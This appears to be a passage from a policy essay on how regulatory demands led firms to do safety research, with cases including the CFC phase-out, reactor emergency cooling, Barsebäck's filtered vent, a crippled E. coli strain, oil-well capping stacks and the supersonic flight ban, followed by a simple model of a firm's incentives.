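DuPont, which made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, and several competitors began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, when regulation seemed likely. Congress passed a law in 1977 to end the use of CFCs in spray cans, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze the other uses. The spray-can ban required little research, because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants.

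Industry blocked the EPA's freeze, and an administration hostile to regulation took office in 1981. Producers ended their research on substitutes at about that time, according to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), which draws on Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). The producers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and without regulation customers had no reason to pay the difference. DuPont had spent roughly $15 million on the research by then.

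Research resumed in 1986, when international limits looked likely again. That September, the industry's lobbying group dropped its opposition to them, and DuPont indicated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1988 DuPont was spending about twice as much in a year as it had spent on its entire first programme.

The work therefore restarted a year before governments signed the treaty, just as the Swedish waste project began before parliament had passed the law.

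It is harder to tell why producers stopped in 1981, because scientific alarm had faded along with the threat of regulation. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, and in 1982 it lowered the estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent. Producers could reasonably have thought the problem was shrinking. But the cost estimates suggest that they would have stopped anyway, since they had no buyers for a substitute at several times the price.

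The science also affected what DuPont did after the treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### Patents before and after 1987

Dugoua tried to measure how much research the treaty caused. She listed 14 molecules that scientists and industry had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, all of them HCFCs or HFCs. She then searched American patents and about 1.8 million scientific articles for the molecules' names, including synonyms.

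Research might have grown after 1987 for reasons unrelated to ozone, so she needed a comparison group. She chose hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that appear in similar kinds of patents but are unrelated to the ozone layer. From 171 of these she picked the 28 whose trends in patent or article counts before 1987 were most similar to those of the substitutes. She also used software that sorts documents by topic to adjust for differences in what the patents and articles were about.

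Dugoua found that each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year after the treaty than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the pre-1987 average of 5.4. Articles increased by more than 500 per cent, from about two a year. The increase in patents became statistically clear in 1989 and the increase in articles in 1990.

A second method gave smaller results. Dugoua treated all 14 substitutes as one and compared them with a weighted mixture of pollutants that matched their earlier record. By this method, patents rose by about 135 per cent, or 84 a year, and articles by 177 per cent. One reason for the difference is that about 40 per cent of the patents name more than one substitute, and the first method counts these once for each substitute. The smaller figure is safer to quote.

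The estimate includes the effects of everything that happened to CFCs after 1987, including the amendments of 1990 and 1992, national laws and the scientific findings of March 1988. Dugoua tested whether consumer pressure could explain the rise by examining six substitutes that companies used only out of the public's sight, for example in large industrial chillers. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too, so consumer boycotts are an unlikely cause. The test doesn't separate the treaty's effect from that of the new science, which may have convinced producers that a complete ban was coming. Dugoua (2025), the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, keeps the conclusion that the treaty increased research.

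### Were the substitutes almost ready?

The main objection to this account is that producers already had substitutes. Chemists had known of HCFCs and HFCs since the 1930s, and air conditioners had run on HCFC-22 for decades. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty, and *The New York Times* reported in 2002 that substitutes were readily available. On this view, the treaty made companies adopt substitutes sooner but did little to create them.

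Companies rarely had to discover new molecules to replace the ozone-destroying chemicals, but they still had to make the substitutes work in equipment such as refrigerators. HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12, does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated older compressors, so engineers had to develop new oils. Among patents mentioning the substitutes, those on lubricants were rare until 1987 and became common after that. Producers also had to find cheap ways to make the gases in bulk, and they didn't know whether the gases were safe to breathe.

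The patent record gives little evidence that firms had finished the work around 1980 and kept it secret. Dugoua argues that such firms would have rushed to patent their substitutes as soon as the treaty created a market, before a competitor did. Monthly patent counts instead climbed gradually, and many of the firms patenting substitutes had never done so before. One small sign of withheld work is that, in the weeks after the signing, DuPont and its rival Allied applied for a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily.

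Both sides can cite the treaty's modest first target. The 50 per cent cut reflected what industry thought it could manage, so governments may have asked only for what was already within reach. In Dugoua's model, however, each cut lowers the cost of the next. Suppose that cutting CFC use by a tenth makes further cuts 10 per cent cheaper. After five such steps, the cost of cutting further has fallen by about 41 per cent, and a ban that looked too expensive in 1987 becomes acceptable in 1990. The model shows how this could happen, but it does not prove that governments went further because of falling costs rather than growing alarm about the ozone hole.

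Counting patents on 14 fluorocarbons also misses much of what replaced CFCs. In January 1988 AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus peel, and other electronics firms changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. In 1993 Foron, an east German manufacturer, began selling a refrigerator cooled by propane and butane, which Greenpeace had promoted. These gases are flammable, but a household refrigerator needs only a few tens of grams. The big chemical companies had little reason to develop them, since nobody could patent butane. The treaty gave producers a strong reason to replace CFCs, but their choice of substitute depended partly on what they could sell.

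### Rivals share the toxicity tests

The clearest example of safety research in this case is a joint programme of animal tests. HFC-134a's formula showed that it contained no chlorine, but experiments were needed to find out whether mechanics could breathe it every working day without harm.

Toxicologists at four companies first pooled what they knew about HFC-134a and HCFC-123 and sent summaries to other producers. In November 1987, two months after the treaty, the producers met in New York and set up the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT). All 17 major producers eventually sponsored it, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety of selected fluorocarbon*, and they extended the tests to six more compounds. A companion project studied how the gases would behave in the atmosphere and what they would break down into.

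The tests of the new refrigerants took seven years, and Duminil (1997) called the conclusions reassuring in *Biological testing of new fluorinated refrigerants*. The longest experiments exposed rats to a gas for two years to see whether it caused cancer. Michael Derelanko, a toxicologist at Allied-Signal, writes in *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives* that the purpose of cooperating was to get the data sooner.

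Sharing made commercial sense because every producer needed the same facts before it could sell a substitute, and a second company would have learned little by repeating a two-year study. The firms still competed over manufacturing methods, which they patented.

The producers were testing their own future products, which is a reason for suspicion, but the programme did report bad news. In 1991 it found benign tumours in the pancreas and testes of male rats that had breathed HCFC-123, and DuPont lowered its recommended limit for workers from 100 parts per million to 10. Tests could not guarantee that employers would respect such limits. In 1997 doctors in Belgium reported liver disease in nine workers who had repeatedly breathed a mixture of HCFC-123 and HCFC-124 from a leaking cooling system.

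Without the phase-out, companies would have had little reason to pay for these studies, since they had already abandoned the substitutes as too expensive. But a deadline alone would have rewarded the first company to sell an untested gas. American law prevented this by requiring the EPA's permission for each substitute in each use. Dugoua counted 1,001 requests for this permission.

### Who had to justify an exemption

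Before the treaty, regulators had to show that CFCs did enough harm to justify restricting them. Once a ban took effect, anyone who wanted an exemption had to show that they had no alternative. A national government requested the exemption, a panel of technical experts reviewed the request, and the treaty's members decided whether to grant it, usually for one or two years at a time.

An *essential use* had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible substitute. Applicants also had to keep their consumption and emissions as low as they economically could. The main example was the asthma inhaler, which used a CFC to push out a measured dose of the drug. Drug companies could not just swap the propellant, because a new one changed how the drug dissolved and how the valves and seals behaved, and regulators wanted clinical evidence for the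 new product. The companies ran their own joint toxicity tests on two HFCs. The first CFC-free inhaler went on sale in Britain in 1995, and the United States banned the most common type of CFC inhaler after 2008. American patients then paid more, because patented inhalers replaced cheap generic ones.

A *critical use* was the equivalent for methyl bromide, a gas that strawberry and tomato growers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting. A government had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Richer countries also had to show that they had research programmes to develop alternatives.

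The rule for methyl bromide explicitly demanded research, but it worked more slowly than the rule for inhalers. In 2005, the year the ban was supposed to begin, the United States got permission to use more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, and American growers kept receiving exemptions until 2016. Alternatives existed, but many cost more or killed fewer pests, so the argument was mostly about lost profit. A drug company that finished its new inhaler had a patented product to sell, while a grower who found a substitute for methyl bromide mainly lost the case for using a cheap and effective gas. Some substitutes were also dangerous. The maker of methyl iodide withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after protests over its toxicity.

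Both exemptions shrank to almost nothing, which suggests that making users keep reapplying puts steady pressure on them. The treaty also exempted some uses without requiring applications, including methyl bromide for treating traded goods against pests and *feedstock*, meaning ozone-destroying chemicals that a factory converts into something else. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments exempted feedstocks on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Feedstock emissions are now large enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery.

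### A second phase-out, for the substitutes

The HFCs that solved the ozone problem are strong greenhouse gases, but so are CFCs. Over a century, HFC-134a traps only about an eighth as much heat per kilogram as CFC-12, so the switch helped the climate at first. But demand for cooling kept growing. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's administrators, reports that HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. Without new limits, HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050.

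In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed an amendment that commits the richer countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut them by 80 per cent by 2045. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Ozone Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Inhalers are again among the hardest cases, because any new propellant has to meet strict medical safety standards.

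The toxicity programme tested whether the gases would harm people who breathed them, so it could not have caught this problem. The companion project studied global warming, and scientists knew by 1990 that HFCs would contribute to it. Governments accepted the risk because the ozone layer was more urgent. That was probably the right choice, though hydrocarbon refrigerators suggest that a rule covering both ozone depletion and warming could have avoided some of the second round of work.

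Enforcement also failed at least once. In 2018 American atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although every country had promised to stop making it by 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the rise came from eastern China. A campaign group found that some Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, which China was itself phasing out. Emissions fell again by 2019 after the Chinese authorities acted.

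Scientists noticed the cheating only because a few stations happened to be downwind. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members could not agree on how to run additional monitoring stations or on new measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also could not explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a particularly strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions would produce.

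### The ozone layer in 2026

The effect of the phase-out on the ozone layer can be measured, which is not yet true of any method of burying nuclear waste. Ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

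The size of the hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept a large area of air very cold. Paul Newman, a leading ozone scientist, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level.

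The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported research suggesting that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could delay the recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full report for release at the end of 2026.

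## What happened when the demand was for a specific safety feature?

The ozone treaty required producers to give up certain chemicals and left them to find substitutes. In the four cases below, authorities instead demanded a specific safeguard against a specific accident. Engineers delivered it each time, within months in one case and within about six years in the slowest. The effect on safety is harder to judge because the accidents have been rare or have never happened.

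### Emergency cooling for American reactors

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, at first about 6 per cent of full power, because the radioactive atoms in its fuel keep decaying. If a large pipe broke in a water-cooled reactor, the water would escape and the fuel could overheat within minutes, so emergency pumps and tanks must quickly refill the core with water.

By 1971 American reactors had emergency cooling systems, but nobody had tested one in a real reactor with a broken pipe. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the AEC's main test site, Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, thought emergency cooling should be so foolproof that fuel would never get a chance to melt, and that any research should go into preventing melting.

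Engineers at the site then tested a small electrically heated model. Steam held back much of the emergency water, which ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The industry disputed the test's relevance because the model was much simpler than a power reactor, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, the assumed safety margins had to be reduced.

The AEC issued interim criteria for cooling systems in June 1971. Local opponents of new plants, helped by the Union of Concerned Scientists, demanded proof that the systems would work. They had leverage because they could raise the question in each plant's licensing hearing, and one licensing board said it knew too little to approve new applications. The AEC moved the dispute into a single national hearing, which began in January 1972.

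Ford and Kendall (1974), who led the opponents' technical work, describe a hearing board made up of AEC employees. The four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen power companies faced a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The opponents' most damaging evidence came from scientists at the AEC's own laboratories, who admitted under questioning that they doubted the computer models behind the criteria.

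The hearing closed in July 1973, and the AEC published final criteria in January 1974. They lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204°C). They also limited how much of the metal could react with steam and required companies to use pessimistic assumptions, such as 20 per cent more decay heat than the standard figure. Manufacturers responded by dividing the fuel into more, thinner rods, so that each rod carried less heat and stayed cooler.

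The opponents still thought the criteria were too weak. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, had asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or cut their power, and the AEC refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

The demand produced a stricter rule in two years, but the experiments to check it took much longer. The main one was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), which the contractor, Phillips, began in 1963 as a $19.4 million programme, according to Idaho National Laboratory. It was not the opponents' idea. The plan was to build a 50-megawatt reactor, fill it with instruments, withhold the coolant and see what happened. Disputes over standards and trouble finding a supplier for the main pumps pushed completion back to 1971, then 1972, then 1973 and beyond.

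The hearings probably helped rescue the project. In 1973 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. In November 1974 the regulators' advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, recommended studying how to improve emergency cooling as well as whether it worked.

LOFT ran its first test with nuclear heat in December 1978, simulating the sudden break of a main pipe. The emergency water reached the core, and the cladding peaked at a little over 500°C, less than half the limit. LOFT had about a sixtieth of the power of a commercial reactor, but the result suggested that the 1974 criteria left a wide margin. In 1988 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, let owners use more realistic calculations.

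The accident at Three Mile Island, three months after that first test, exposed a weakness in the demand. The 1972–73 hearings had concentrated on large broken pipes, but in this accident a valve stuck open and water leaked out slowly. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission later criticised regulators and industry for their preoccupation with large breaks.

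The criteria still influence research. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) traces how they shaped fifty years of tests. American companies now want to keep fuel in reactors for longer, and the review considers whether fuel kept in longer could fragment and disperse if the reactor loses coolant.

### A filter at Barsebäck

The two Barsebäck reactors stood on the Swedish coast about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. Denmark had no nuclear power plants of its own, and Meyer (2019), a historian of the Danish anti-nuclear movement, describes annual marches demanding that Barsebäck be closed. After Three Mile Island, the Swedish government instead made the plant's continued operating licence conditional on a filter to limit what would escape in a meltdown (Persson, 1985, *The Filtered Venting System Under Construction at Barsebäck*).

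In a meltdown, steam and hydrogen can build up and burst the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor. Operators can prevent that by releasing gas, but the gas carries radioactive particles.

According to *FILTRA Progress report* (1981), regulators, reactor owners, the manufacturer Asea-Atom and the research company Studsvik began working on the problem together in February 1980. In May 1981, Parliament approved the guidelines for reducing large releases, with particular attention to reactors near big cities.

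Their solution was a concrete silo about 40 metres tall, holding some 10,000 cubic metres of gravel. If the pressure in a containment rises too high, a metal disc bursts and the gas flows through a pipe into the silo. Steam condenses on the cold stones, and radioactive particles, including caesium, stick to the wet surfaces. The chimney releases mostly gases that do not condense, including radioactive xenon and krypton. The gravel can't stop these two, but they disperse and do not contaminate the ground. The system starts without an operator, and the stones can absorb heat for about a day.

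The filter was ready in 1985, less than six years after the project began. Sweden then required every other reactor to have one by the end of 1988. Engineers made these later filters much smaller by forcing the gas through nozzles into a tank of chemically treated water. All the filters were meant to limit releases to 0.1 per cent of the caesium in a reactor the size of Barsebäck's. France fitted its reactors with sand filters, and Germany and Switzerland adopted wet scrubbers or metal-fibre filters, mostly after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

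No Swedish reactor has needed its filter. The best evidence for the idea comes from Fukushima in 2011, where the reactors had vents but no dedicated filters. Without power, operators struggled to open the vents. Containments leaked, and hydrogen exploded in three of the buildings. Between 1 and 3 per cent of the caesium-137 in the three melted cores reached the air, 10 to 30 times the Swedish target. A filter would have helped only with gas that went through the vent, and some escaped by other routes. But a disc that bursts by itself would have avoided much of the delay in venting.

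In 2013 Japan's new regulator required reactors of the Fukushima type to have filtered vents before they could restart. In the United States, the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents in 2012 for 31 similar reactors. The commissioners chose stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 they abandoned work on a rule that might have required filters.

Barsebäck's two reactors closed in 1999 and 2005 despite the filter. Opponents waited twenty years after Three Mile Island for the first closure, but in the meantime their pressure had probably helped bring filters to reactors that nobody was protesting against.

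### A bacterium that could not survive outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually grew the result in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried about what would happen if a strain carrying a tumour virus or a toxin gene escaped. In July 1974 a group of the scientists doing this work, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Most did, until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that work could resume under precautions.

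The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976. The risks remained hypothetical (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and most companies decided to follow them voluntarily (Johnson, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, 1982).

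The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical protection, from an ordinary laboratory up to sealed cabinets, and a level of biological protection, meaning a host organism that would die if it escaped. Many experiments with mammalian genes required a host so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million would keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. No such host existed when scientists first proposed the idea at Asilomar. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that the geneticist Roy Curtiss suggested crippling the standard laboratory strain, K-12, and volunteered to do it himself.

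Curtiss expected the work to be quick, but it took most of two years. The main step was to remove the bacterium's ability to make diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall that human tissue does not contain. Without a supply of it, a growing cell bursts. Some of the first mutants survived anyway by making a slimy coating, so Curtiss's group removed that ability too. They also added a need for thymidine, a component of DNA, and made the cells sensitive to bile and sunlight. They named the strain chi-1776 for the American bicentennial, and the NIH certified it in December 1976.

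Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, describes the general design principle of deleting genes outright where possible, or disabling a function with two separate mutations, so that one chance mutation cannot restore the function.

The strain met the guidelines' requirements. Researchers in Wisconsin tried repeatedly to establish it in rats and mice raised without gut bacteria, the easiest animals to colonise, but failed each time and found no living cells up to two months later. The strain was also usable, though irritating to work with, because it grew slowly and traces of detergent on glassware could kill it. In 1978 a Harvard group used it to make a precursor of rat insulin.

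But the work on chi-1776 also led people to ask whether ordinary K-12 was dangerous. After decades in laboratories, K-12 had become bad at colonising people. Curtiss concluded that experiments with it were harmless and asked the NIH to relax its rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. The NIH greatly eased its requirements for K-12 in January 1979, as the National Library of Medicine's *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* explains. About two years after the crippled strain's certification, most laboratories no longer needed it.

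This is the clearest case of a demand producing the requested safeguard, but also the case where the safeguard probably mattered least. The knowledge the demand produced about the hazard was more valuable. A ban would have produced neither, and without rules the knowledge would probably have come more slowly, because few people would have had a reason to feed weakened bacteria to germ-free rats. Researchers were still using the technique in 2015, when two American teams engineered *E. coli* that depend on an amino acid not found in nature.

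### Caps for runaway wells

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Oil flowed for 87 days. Drilling companies had told regulators that they could handle such a blowout, but BP had to design its equipment during the spill. It stopped the flow on 15 July with a *capping stack*, a tall set of valves that remotely operated vehicles fitted over the wellhead. Oil can pass through the open valves while the stack is being fitted. Engineers then close them one at a time and watch whether the well holds the pressure.

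The Obama administration halted deepwater drilling in May and lifted the moratorium in October, but companies still needed a permit for each well. BOEMRE, the federal offshore regulator, issued a notice effective 8 November that required operators to show they had adequate resources to contain a blowout. A company official also had to sign a statement that the operator would comply with all the rules.

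Oil companies had started work on containment before the notice. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a shared containment company, later the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC). A rival group formed around Helix, a contractor that had worked on the BP spill. Both groups had equipment available by early 2011.

The first permit went to Noble Energy on 28 February 2011, for a well in 6,500 feet of water that it had begun in April 2010. BOEMRE said the company had shown that it could contain a subsea blowout, and according to Marine Link it had contracted to use the Helix group's stack. *Gulf Rig Permits Pick-Up* (Buchanan, 2011) reported that more permits followed over the next four weeks, including one for Chevron, which relied on MWCC's equipment. In June Shell wanted to drill at 9,800 feet, deeper than the 8,000 feet MWCC's stack was rated for. The company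 got the rating raised to 10,000 feet, and the regulator approved the application, according to Offshore's *MWCC capping stack now approved for 10,000 ft water depth* (2011).

The first permit came sixteen weeks after the notice. Companies could move that fast because BP had already shown that a stack could work. The condition made them keep one ready, with ships and contracts to deliver it, and pay for it together. They had a strong reason to agree quickly, since idle rigs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

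Regulators also tested the equipment. In July 2012 BSEE, a successor agency to BOEMRE, ordered an unannounced drill in which MWCC had to bring a 100-ton stack from its store near Houston, lower it to the seabed and pressurise it. The stack passed. A drill on a prepared wellhead is easier than a real blowout with debris and escaping gas, but it is better evidence than a signed statement. The approval of the Swedish rock at Sternö included no comparable test.

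A capping stack shortens a spill but does not protect the crew on the rig. Separate rules cover the well design, the cement and the blowout preventer (the valve assembly that failed in 2010). No deepwater blowout in the Gulf has needed capping since then, so how useful the stacks are in practice is still unknown.

### A speed limit in place of a noise limit

The American ban on supersonic flight over land offered aircraft makers no such route. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves, which merge on their way down and reach people on the ground as a boom. After tests over cities provoked a public backlash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1973 barred civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States. Because the rule limited speed regardless of noise, a manufacturer that built a much quieter supersonic aircraft still could not have flown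 it that fast over land.

The FAA's reason, according to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), was that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom and nobody could monitor booms reliably. The agency said even then that quiet supersonic flight might become possible, and it granted special permission for tests, but it never said how quiet an aircraft would have to be.

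*Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), which argues for repealing the ban on supersonic flight over land, collects evidence of the ban's effect on investment. It cites the aircraft maker Gulfstream, which called overland routes essential because only a quarter of small civil aircraft operations are over water. In a survey, most business-jet operators put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero under the ban and 50 per cent without it. The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* adds that the most advanced supersonic airliner in 2000 was the same one that was flying in 1969.

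That comparison overstates the ban's effect. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban, and Concorde burned so much fuel that it struggled even on ocean routes. Research on quieter designs also continued, but with public money. In 2012 NASA-funded researchers reported wind-tunnel models with a boom that people would perceive as about 79 decibels, compared with a typical 105 to 110 for Concorde.

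NASA's X-59 is the full-size test. Its long, thin nose keeps the shock waves from merging, and NASA (2026) expects people on the ground to hear a thump of about 75 decibels. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026), and has since reached its intended cruise of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. After the 25th flight, in August, NASA (2026) said nobody had yet measured the thump, because the booms of the accompanying aircraft drowned it out. It scheduled the first acoustic tests for later in the year.

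The government has not waited for the results. An executive order of 6 June 2025 required the FAA to repeal the speed ban by December. The agency missed that deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, operators could fly supersonic over land if they showed that any boom's pressure at the surface would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured 1.94, according to CEI, a free-market think tank that supports the change. The 1973 ban stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that comments closed on 17 August, that the House has passed a bill to force the change, and that final noise standards are due by June 2027.

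The proposed limit suits a different technique from the X-59's. At certain speeds and altitudes, warmer air below the aircraft bends its shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground, as Boom Supersonic demonstrated in February 2025. The FAA says the rule would not permit low-boom aircraft whose thump exceeds the limit, because it wants more research first.

Aero Corner's *The FAA’s Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (2026) reports objections from the environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club, and from acousticians who say that pressure does not capture how loud or annoying a boom is. A limit on peak pressure also does not reward designers for making the pressure rise gradually, which is largely why a shaped aircraft sounds quieter.

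### What the rules cost reactor builders

Critics of nuclear regulation accept that a single demand may be reasonable but argue that the accumulated demands priced reactors out of the market. Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, made the best-known case for this view in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). American plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million. Plants of the same size finished in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion, although consumer prices had risen only by a factor of 2.2.

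Cohen attributed the difference to "regulatory ratcheting", in which rules only get tighter. Between the early and late 1970s, he wrote, new requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent, the piping by 50 per cent and the electrical cable by 36 per cent. Construction time grew from seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980, and owners paid interest throughout. Cohen estimated that the delay doubled the cost and that the additional labour and materials doubled it again.

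In a 2016 study of reactor costs in seven countries, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus also found a steep rise in the United States. Even without interest and after adjusting for inflation, reactors finished after Three Mile Island had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

The usual reply is that regulation explains only part of this. A 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, led by Philip Eash-Gates and Magdalena Klemun, found that "soft" items such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the increase in American nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that increase. Workers also got much less done per hour than the industry assumed. Critics can fairly answer that some of the supervision was there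 to satisfy inspectors, so the study does not show exactly how much of the increase came from regulation.

Cohen's side has a harder time explaining why costs varied between plants. Lovering and colleagues found that reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt, although they all had the same regulator. In South Korea, which repeatedly built similar designs, costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008, even though those plants also had emergency cooling and strong containments.

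Charles Komanoff, an energy economist who opposed nuclear power, agreed with Cohen that safety rules drove costs up, and calculated that costs rose 142 per cent in real terms between 1971 and 1978. But Komanoff thought most of the rules were justified, because operating more reactors revealed more defects. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables, disabling the emergency cooling of one reactor. Regulators then told owners to separate and protect their cables. Some of the additional cable and concrete that Cohen counted as waste was there to prevent a single fire from disabling a reactor's emergency cooling again.

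The critics' strongest argument is about timing. Plant owners often received new requirements halfway through construction and had to tear out finished work, which cost far more than designing the feature in from the start. Under a rule the NRC adopted in the 1980s, its staff must show that a change to an approved plant would substantially improve safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection.

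That test later counted against the filtered vent. The NRC's staff estimated in 2012 that a filter would cost about $15 million per reactor, a small fraction of the price of a plant. But a severe accident at any one reactor is so unlikely that the filter's expected benefit was less than its cost. The staff still recommended filters, citing uncertainty in the accident probabilities, but the commissioners were not persuaded.

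## What decides whether a demand leads to research or only to delay?

A demand leads to research when a firm expects the research to raise its chance of approval enough to repay the cost, and when it has no cheaper way to get approved. American limits on car exhaust and on sulphur from power stations led to research in the 1970s. At about the same time, a rule demanded airbags from the same carmakers, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years. In most of the cases, research began where the applicants or their suppliers could meet the condition and believed that the government would enforce it. The quality of the research depended more on whether anyone could test the result and on who judged it.

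### A firm weighing up its licence

Suppose a licence is worth 1,000 to a firm and the safety research would cost 100. The research is worth its cost if it raises the chance of approval by more than 10 percentage points. Whether it does depends on how hard the rule is to meet.

| Rule | Chance of approval without research | Chance with research | Gain from research | Does the firm pay 100 for it? |
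|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.95 | 1 | 50 | No |
| Hard but reachable | 0.05 | 0.6 | 550 | Yes, and it nets 450 |
| Nearly impossible | 0 | 0.02 | 20 | No |

Firms do no research under a lax rule, because they can already sell their product, or under a nearly impossible one, because they give up. People who back a severe rule in the hope that nobody will meet it are therefore likely to prompt research only if the rule is easier to meet than they think. Sweden's Centre Party seems to have misjudged its nuclear waste law in this way, since the reactor owners thought they could satisfy it.

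The 1,000 is how much more the licence is worth to the firm than its next best choice. A power company that can keep an old plant running loses little if nobody licenses a new one, so the same rule gives it less reason to do research. Sharing the cost gives each firm more reason to do it. If 17 firms split the research equally, as the CFC producers might have split their toxicity tests, each pays about 6, so the research is worthwhile even for a firm that gains only 20.

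A firm may also expect the government to give way. If it puts the chance of that at 90 per cent, research matters only in the other tenth of cases. Under the hard but reachable rule, research is then worth 55, which is less than it costs, so the firm waits. Research becomes worthwhile once the firm puts the chance of the government giving way below about 82 per cent.

### When persuasion is cheaper

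Lobbying and impressive reports can also raise the chance of approval. Suppose approval is worth 1,000 and spending 30 on them adds 0.5 to the chance under the hard but reachable rule. That nets 470, against 450 for research, so a firm that does only one of the two will choose lobbying and reports. If a more independent judge lets the same spending add only 0.1, it nets 70, far less than research. The two options are equal when the spending adds 0.48.

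A firm can do both research and reports. If a judge who already likes the reports gives little credit for research, the two together might reach only 0.6. Research then adds 0.05, and the firm skips it. If the judge counts them separately, the firm pays for both.

These numbers are invented, and a real firm can only guess at its chances. The model also predicts a firm's research spending, not whether anyone ends up safer.

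### Catalytic converters

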